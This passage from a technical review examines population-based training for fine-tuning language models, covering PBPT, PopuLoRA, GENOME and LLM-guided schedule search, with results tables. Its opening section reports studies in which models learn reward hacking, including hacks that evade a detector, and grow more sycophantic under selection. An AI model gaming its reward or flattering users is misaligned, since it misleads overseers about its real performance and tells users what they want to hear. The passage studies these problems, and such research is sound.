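Such exploits can also arise in a run without selection. If an unwanted behaviour increases the training reward, a model can learn it directly through gradient descent, which researchers call reward hacking. Recent studies of language models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question, compares their rewards and uses gradient descent to make those with higher rewards more likely. In the deliberately flawed settings of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models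 trained with standard GRPO hacked the reward at a high rate. Penalising the hacks that a detector could find led to a high rate of hacks that it missed. On two reasoning tasks in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple condition for when this kind of training does harm. Suppose an automatic checker accepts a fraction p of a model's answers, and a fraction q of the accepted answers are hacks. The fraction of answers that are truly correct is p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

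(1 − q)ṗ − pq̇

where the dots mean rates of change. The first term is the gain from having more answers accepted, and the second is the loss as more of the accepted answers are hacks. For example, if acceptance rises from 50 to 60 per cent while the hacked share rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 45 to 42 per cent. No copying between workers is involved.

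Some evidence also suggests that selecting on a score need not encourage reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a program selected research agents by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested three agents from the successful lineage for reward hacking on 38 cases from a type of task not used in selection. The rate fell from 55 per cent to 39 and then 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an agent designed by people. The researchers had deliberately separated the score the agents optimised from the grade used to select them, which may have helped. The overall fall was about nine cases in a single lineage, and the paper does not identify which changes to the agents caused it.

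Selection may also favour one fault and not another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested training on answers that a separate reward model had picked from a model's own output. It reports that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, grew consistently and decreased in only 10 per cent of runs. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 percentage points on average, but that change was not statistically significant. However, the reward model selected among answers rather than workers, and the model was then trained on the chosen answers by ordinary means.

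The closest comparison with gradient-based training uses evolution strategies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by this method and reported that it was less susceptible to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the update as

θ ← θ + α(1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where each εᵢ is a random change to all the weights, Zᵢ is how far the changed model's reward lies above or below the average in standard deviations, N is the number of changes tried and α is the learning rate. All the trial models contribute to one new set of weights and then disappear. PBT instead keeps whole workers, trains them by gradient descent and lets lineages compete for many rounds. The lower rate of hacking under evolution strategies therefore can't be assumed to apply to PBT.

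*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a model's weights, choosing among its answers and rewriting its prompt. It argues that no optimisation method is always the most vulnerable to scoring faults, because vulnerability depends on where the fault lies and whether the method can reach it. The same reasoning suggests that PBT will be more vulnerable than gradient descent to some faults and less vulnerable to others.

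### What a controlled comparison would have to show

To isolate the effect of selection, a researcher could train four sets of populations with the same gradient-descent loss, which should not reward the trait in question:

| Population | Copying | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not used |
| B | At random | Not used |
| C | By rank | Does not reward the trait |
| D | By rank | Rewards the trait |

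If selection spreads the trait because of its effect on fitness, the trait should become more common in D than in any other population. Population C controls for the possibility that the trait spreads only because good workers happen to have it, like the habit of turning left in the earlier example. Population B would show how often copying spreads the trait by chance. Measuring the trait immediately before and after each round of copying would also separate the selection term from the training term in the Price equation.

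Krueger and colleagues had equivalents of A and D. Their context swapping had much the same effect as C because it removed the benefit of the trait. They did not include random copying.

A fifth set of populations could have the faulty score directly in the training reward and no copying. Comparing it with D would show whether gradient descent or selection exploits the same fault more. Both would need equal computation and an independent test for the unwanted behaviour. The models' earlier training also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking without PBT, used models from before reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers became a standard part of training, so that hacking learned earlier would not confuse the results.

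The number of populations matters more than the number of workers in each. If a harmless trait starts in one of 20 workers and copying is random, it will take over in about 5 per cent of populations. One takeover would therefore be weak evidence of selection, but by this calculation three or more in ten populations would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

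## What has population-based training done in language-model fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as logic puzzles and coding problems. The checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gradient descent makes the rewarded answers more likely. RLVR is a kind of fine-tuning because the model has already learned from a large body of text.

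RLVR runs have the problems PBT was meant to solve. Xu and colleagues point out that a run can collapse and never recover, and that the best settings may change as the model improves. They also say PBT has rarely been used on language models. One obstacle is that each worker would need its own copy of several billion weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For a table W of d × d weights, the adapter consists of two narrow tables, A and B, with d rows and r columns each, and the model uses W plus a multiple of BAᵀ. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. All the workers can start from the same frozen model, so the exploit step copies only the adapter and its optimiser state.

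### How PBPT decides which workers to change

In Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT), the method of Xu and colleagues, each worker regularly tests a recent checkpoint on a set of validation tasks. It saves the score and its running time, counting only active hours, to shared storage. It then compares its score with those of the other workers at the same running time. If worker A has run for 20 hours and worker B for 31, A looks up B's last score from B's first 20 hours.

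Counting training steps would be less fair, because PBPT can change how much work a step involves. In one round of training, a worker may attempt 8 to 96 tasks and write 3 to 16 answers to each, so a round can involve from 24 to 1,536 answers.

With eight workers, the top six always continue unchanged, whereas in DexPBT the middle-ranked workers would mutate. Either of the bottom two copies a stronger worker only if it trails the best score by the minimum gap described earlier. If the gap is smaller than that but still exceeds both 2 per cent of the best score and a tenth of the standard deviation, the worker keeps its weights and mutates. Otherwise, it continues unchanged. For example, if the best worker scores 80 and the standard deviation is 1, a worker on 79 continues unchanged.

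The worker can copy a current leader or a high-scoring earlier checkpoint. If the checkpoint is its own, the worker returns to an earlier point in its training. The program also forces a copy or a mutation if a worker crashes or produces no new score for 2.5 hours.

The worker copies the source's weights and optimiser state in full, but it combines the two sets of hyperparameters. For each hyperparameter, it is equally likely to keep its own value or take the source's, a step known as crossover. Each hyperparameter then has a 20 per cent chance of mutating. Mutation scales numerical values by the same random factors as in DexPBT, and it can switch options such as the training objective. After any change, the worker must run for at least 40 minutes before it can change again.

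On the logic puzzles, 55 hyperparameters could mutate, and 35 of them set how often each family of puzzles came up in training. A mutation changed about 11 hyperparameters on average, so it is hard to tell from a mutated worker's success which change helped.

### Results on four benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested PBPT on Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They compared eight PBPT workers with eight independent runs that had the same processors and training time. Both groups began from settings the researchers had tuned by hand, though PBPT mutated five of its workers before training started.

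| Benchmark | What the model does | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Model | Hours per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | Solves logic puzzles | 161,213 | 229 | 4B | 66 |
| Nemotron | Answers maths, science, programming and formatting tasks | 81,725 | 512 | 4B | 66 |
| Gaia2 | Handles email, calendars and contacts as an assistant | 458 | 153 | 9B | 90 |
| AppWorld | Writes code to operate simulated apps | 90 | 55 | 4B | 66 |

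Here 4B means four billion weights. Either method took 2,880 processor-hours on Gaia2 and 2,112 on each of the others.

The next table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over the last fifth of training. The last two columns are for the worker with the highest validation average, which a user would probably keep. AppWorld has two test sets, and Nemotron appears twice because the researchers repeated that experiment with the larger model.

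| Test | Average, independent runs | Average, PBPT | Chosen worker, independent runs | Chosen worker, PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron, 4B | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron, 9B | 55.0 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT's average was higher on every test, including Gaia2, for which the paper gives the results as a graph. Much of the improvement was among the weakest workers. On the Enigmata test, the score of the worker with the lowest validation average rose from 73.03 to 77.03, while the score of the one with the highest rose from 78.00 to 78.12. Copying alone would have this effect, even if it never produced a better model.

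The chosen worker gained more on Nemotron and on AppWorld's normal tasks, between 5 and 8 points. On AppWorld's challenge tasks, PBPT's chosen worker scored 4 points lower than the best independent run. Validation scores predicted performance on these tasks poorly. The PBPT worker with the lowest validation average scored 67.2 on them, 3 points more than the worker with the highest.

A stricter baseline started eight workers with the same settings that PBPT had after its initial mutation and trained them independently, in effect a random search near the tuned settings. On Nemotron with the 4B model, these workers averaged only 45.9, but the chosen one scored 60.0. Comparing only chosen workers, PBPT therefore led random search by 2 points and the hand-tuned settings by 5. On AppWorld's normal tasks, random search did badly on both measures, and PBPT's chosen worker led by 14 points.

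### Copying alone did most of the work on the puzzles

Xu and colleagues also ran PBPT on Enigmata without mutation. All the workers therefore kept the same hyperparameters throughout and could pass on only weights and optimiser states, much as in Doulazmi and colleagues' experiment with simulated robots. Xu's team ran each method from the tuned settings and again from deliberately poor ones, with twice the learning rate, more passes over each batch of answers, and larger changes to the model allowed at each update.

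| Average test accuracy | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.40 | 40.87 |
| Selection only | 77.73 | 70.07 |
| Full PBPT | 77.59 | 76.40 |

Starting from the tuned settings, copying gave the whole gain, and mutation made no visible difference. Starting from the poor settings, copying gave 29 of the 36 points, even though every worker kept training with the same harmful hyperparameters. The independent runs improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. With selection, a worker that began to deteriorate could copy one that was still doing well or return to an earlier checkpoint.

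The scores in the table come from the last fifth of training, after the independent runs had declined, so they probably overstate the benefit to a careful user, who would stop a deteriorating run and keep its best checkpoint. A useful extra baseline would be single runs that return to their own best checkpoint whenever they deteriorate, which would show how much of the recovery requires a population.

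When training started from the poor settings, mutation added another 6 points. By the end, the typical learning rate had fallen from 0.0001 to 0.000027, and the number of answers per task had risen from 4 to 10. Mutations in this experiment were larger and more frequent than in the main runs, with factors of up to 2.5 instead of 1.5, which made it easier to move away from the poor settings.

### Mutation without copying

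A version with the opposite restriction let weak workers mutate their settings but not copy other workers' weights. On Nemotron it averaged 52.2 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the independent runs and 60.6 for full PBPT. On AppWorld's normal tasks it averaged 77.8, less than a point above the independent runs and 7 points below full PBPT. Changing the settings during training therefore helped little on these tasks unless workers could also inherit one another's weights.

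Xu and colleagues then tested whether PBPT's advantage came only from finding better settings. They combined the final Nemotron settings of all eight workers into one set, using medians for numbers and majority votes for options, and trained eight new models with it from the beginning. These did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT. Like the similar test from 2017, this one doesn't show whether PBPT's remaining advantage came from the changing schedule or the copied weights.

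### What selection favoured

Early in training on Enigmata, selection favoured large updates that took little compute. The learning rate rose at first and then fell, while the number of answers per task tended to increase later. More answers give a more precise estimate of which way to change the weights, but they take longer to produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that careful updates help later in training because useful learning signals become rarer as the model improves.

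PBPT favours quick updates partly because it compares workers after equal running time. A worker whose updates finish sooner has made more of them by then, which raises its fitness. If PBPT compared workers after equal numbers of updates, as PB2 does, that advantage would disappear and the early schedule might look different.

Two training objectives, RLOO and GSPO, remained in use among the workers throughout the main Enigmata run. RLOO uses each batch of answers for a single update, while GSPO reuses the batch for several updates and limits how far the model can move from the version that generated the answers. The settings in the best checkpoint's lineage switched back and forth between quite different combinations instead of following a smooth schedule.

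In a larger run with 16 workers, accuracy rose as policy entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. A model with low entropy gives similar answers each time, which raises accuracy if those answers are usually right but leaves less variety to learn from. Doulazmi and colleagues found that greedy selection encouraged this tradeoff in simulated robots.

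The correlation between accuracy and entropy doesn't show that selection was the cause, because both can change steadily during any RLVR run. PBPT could also turn on a correction that pushes entropy back towards its starting level. In the run that started from poor settings, four of the eight workers ended with the correction on, which gives no sign that selection favoured either setting.

Gradient descent and selection mostly had the same target in these experiments, because the same checker supplied both the training reward and the fitness. The exception was AppWorld, where a model that passed three of a task's four checks earned a training reward of 0.75, but only complete success counted towards fitness. Selection could therefore favour a worker that finished some tasks over one that nearly finished a larger number.

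### A setting that changes the test

PBPT could also change the evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words during a test. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable word. Training always used a temperature of 1, so the evaluation temperature didn't affect how training updated the weights. But a setting that raised a worker's validation score could still spread to other workers. On Enigmata and Nemotron, PBPT could set the temperature anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75, while the independent runs kept the initial value. In the two assistant benchmarks, PBPT could also change the length limit for each message.

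The reported test scores used each worker's own current settings, so part of PBPT's lead could come from better settings at test time, such as temperature. Users can get this gain by choosing the same temperature, but they could also do so for an independently trained model. Trying several temperatures for the baseline on its validation tasks would have made the comparison fairer.

Xu and colleagues checked this by running PBPT again with the evaluation settings fixed.

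| Average test score | Independent runs | PBPT, fixed evaluation | PBPT, evaluation can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 4B | 49.3 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |

Most of the lead remained on the first two tests and a little over half on the third. These are single runs, so chance may account for some of the differences between the two PBPT columns.

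There was no such rerun on Enigmata, but the selection-only version is a similar check, because switching off mutation also fixed the temperature. It did as well as full PBPT from the tuned settings, so a change in temperature can't explain that gain. Mutation added 6 points from the poor settings, and temperature may explain part of that.

### One population per condition

Most of these results come from a single PBPT population. With the 9B model on Nemotron, the independent runs averaged 55.0 ± 3.4 and PBPT averaged 63.8 ± 0.6, where ± gives the standard deviation among eight workers. The 0.6 for PBPT therefore doesn't measure the variation among repeated populations.

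The only full repeat was on Nemotron with the 4B model, where the second population averaged 59.8 and the first 60.6. If populations generally vary by about that much, chance could easily explain the difference between 77.73 and 77.59 on Enigmata, but not an 11-point lead over the independent runs.

The experiments are also small by current standards. The largest model had nine billion weights, and the workers trained only rank-8 adapters. PBT's worst results with simulated robots appeared only in very long runs, and 66 hours may be too short to reveal a similar problem here. Most of the researchers work at Apple, but the experiments used open models and are not evidence that the company trains its own models with PBPT.

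### Teachers and students

PBPT's workers all learn the same tasks. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) instead evolved two populations with opposing aims. Four teachers wrote short programming problems, such as working out what a given function returns, four students tried to solve them, and a program checked every problem and answer. The teachers and students were all LoRA adapters on one frozen model with seven billion weights.

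A teacher's reward for a valid problem is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of the student's attempts that succeed. If every attempt fails, the reward is zero. With eight attempts, the teacher receives 0.875 for a problem the student solves once, and nothing for one it always or never solves. Teachers therefore get the most reward from problems that the student can solve but rarely does.

Each adapter's fitness is a rating of how well it does against the other group, similar to Elo but with an allowance for uncertainty. Every ten steps, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group, which is one teacher and one student. Unlike in standard PBT, the replacement's hyperparameters stay the same and its weights change. Some replacements are copies of an adapter with random noise added, and others combine two parent adapters, for example by taking each layer from one or the other.

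The baseline was a single model that wrote problems for itself. It soon solved nearly all of them because it had learned to write easy ones. By step 100, one of its problems was a function that multiplied a number by three. The population's problems kept getting longer and more complex. On separate coding tests, the population's members averaged 78.7 per cent on HumanEval+ and 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 76.8 and 17.3 for the single model. On seven mathematics tests, they averaged 38.2, compared with 34.1.

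Selection may have contributed little to this result. One teacher and one student, with no population to select from, already beat the single model on most of the tests, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles was the main cause. They varied the population size but did not compare four teachers and four students with and without replacement. Each adapter also received as much training as the single model, so the population of eight received about eight times as much in total. Sharing the frozen model kept the population's running time to 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single model.

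Unlike altering hyperparameters, altering weights also lowers performance at first. New adapters took 10 to 20 steps to recover their parents' performance, but the next replacement came after 10, so some may have faced selection before they had fully recovered.

The single model's policy entropy fell almost to zero without any copying between workers, so gradient descent alone can cause such a fall. Falling entropy in PBPT is therefore weak evidence about selection.

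### Evolution without further training

The role of selection is clearer when no gradient descent takes place between rounds. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, GENOME. It starts with ten adapters for a two-billion-weight model, each fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a different kind of data, and mixes them at random to form the first population of ten.

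In each of ten rounds, the program scores the models on 200 examples of a new task. It picks pairs of parents with probability proportional to their scores f₁ and f₂, and gives the child the weights

w = (f₁w₁ + f₂w₂)/(f₁ + f₂)

so a parent scoring 60 counts for 1.5 times as much as one scoring 40. It then adds a little random noise to some of the models and selects the next population, keeping the best and drawing the rest with probability proportional to their scores. A fuller version, GENOME+, also moves each model towards successful ones and away from the worst, and combines the answers of the final top three.

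On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the best of the original ten adapters scored 40.8 per cent, GENOME 49.3 and GENOME+ 51.2. On DROP, which asks questions about passages of text, the same three scored 30.4, 35.3 and 47.1. The GENOME and GENOME+ scores are averages over five runs on test questions not used for selection.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GENOME+ with random selection instead of selection by score, a control that the PBPT and PopuLoRA experiments lack. Its scores fell from 51.2 to 45.0 on GSM8K and from 47.1 to 38.5 on DROP. Combining three models' answers at the end also mattered. Without that step, GENOME+ scored 37.0 on DROP, so most of its advantage over GENOME on that test came from using three models instead of one.

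A weighted average of two parents always lies between them, so without noise GENOME could never leave the space between its ten original adapters. Mixing adapters can bring out skills the models already have, but it is unlikely to supply a fact that none of them has learned. This may be why the method helped more with reasoning than with knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, GENOME+ improved on the best original adapter by 24 per cent for subjects such as mathematics and physics, but by 6 per cent for subjects such as law and history.

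GENOME needs little compute, however. A run took between about 15 minutes and just over an hour on one consumer graphics card, not counting the time spent training the original adapters.

### Letting a language model choose the changes

PBPT changes settings at random and relies on selection to remove the bad choices. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the settings instead. Their system, built at Amazon, trains a model for a while, then gives the training curves to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude diagnoses what is going wrong, proposes new settings and picks the checkpoint to continue from. The results form a tree in which each branch is a different schedule. Claude also decides every 15 minutes whether to continue the current run.

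In a chemistry task, for example, a measure of how far the model had drifted from its starting point rose sixteenfold, while the model's answers got longer but no better. Claude raised the penalty for drifting fivefold, and validation accuracy went from 31.0 to 33.2 per cent. Random mutation might have made the same change, but it can't identify a problem and choose a change to fix it.

The search can also continue from a result that looks worse. In a music-theory task, the second phase lowered validation accuracy from 70.0 to 67.2 per cent. The third phase continued from that result and reached 83.0 per cent, and the fourth reached 87.0. Greedy selection might have discarded the branch after the second phase.

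Across four scientific and musical tasks, the system's final scores were 6 to 15 per cent higher than with grid search, which tries every combination of a few settings. On WildSci, a set of science questions, it scored 58.5 per cent, compared with 53.0 for grid search and 55.8 for random search. Fang and colleagues did not run PBT, because eight workers would have needed 256 processors at the same time on their system. Their method needs fewer processors at once than PBT, but not necessarily less total computation, since their own searches took between 4,159 and 10,013 processor-hours.

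In the best schedules, the limit on answer length and the number of answers per task never went down, while the learning rate and the sampling temperature changed direction at least once on every task. PBPT, a very different search method, also tended to increase the number of answers per task. The similarity is only suggestive, because published training recipes often increase answer length and the number of answers in stages, and Claude may have learned to do this from them.

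Fang and colleagues also tried the music-theory schedule on the other three tasks. It matched the full search on WildSci and slightly beat it on chemistry, at 41.3 to 40.5 per cent. On biomedical questions it scored 36.2, well below the full search's 42.6 and below the 39.0 of a fixed, hand-tuned configuration. Reusing a schedule from another task may therefore save a search or give worse results than hand-tuning, even with the same model and amount of data.

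Fang and colleagues call it a natural next step to combine the two approaches by having a language model propose the mutations for a whole population. In preliminary attempts, Xu and colleagues had a language-model agent make PBPT's decisions, and found the results fragile and very sensitive to the prompt and the choice of agent.
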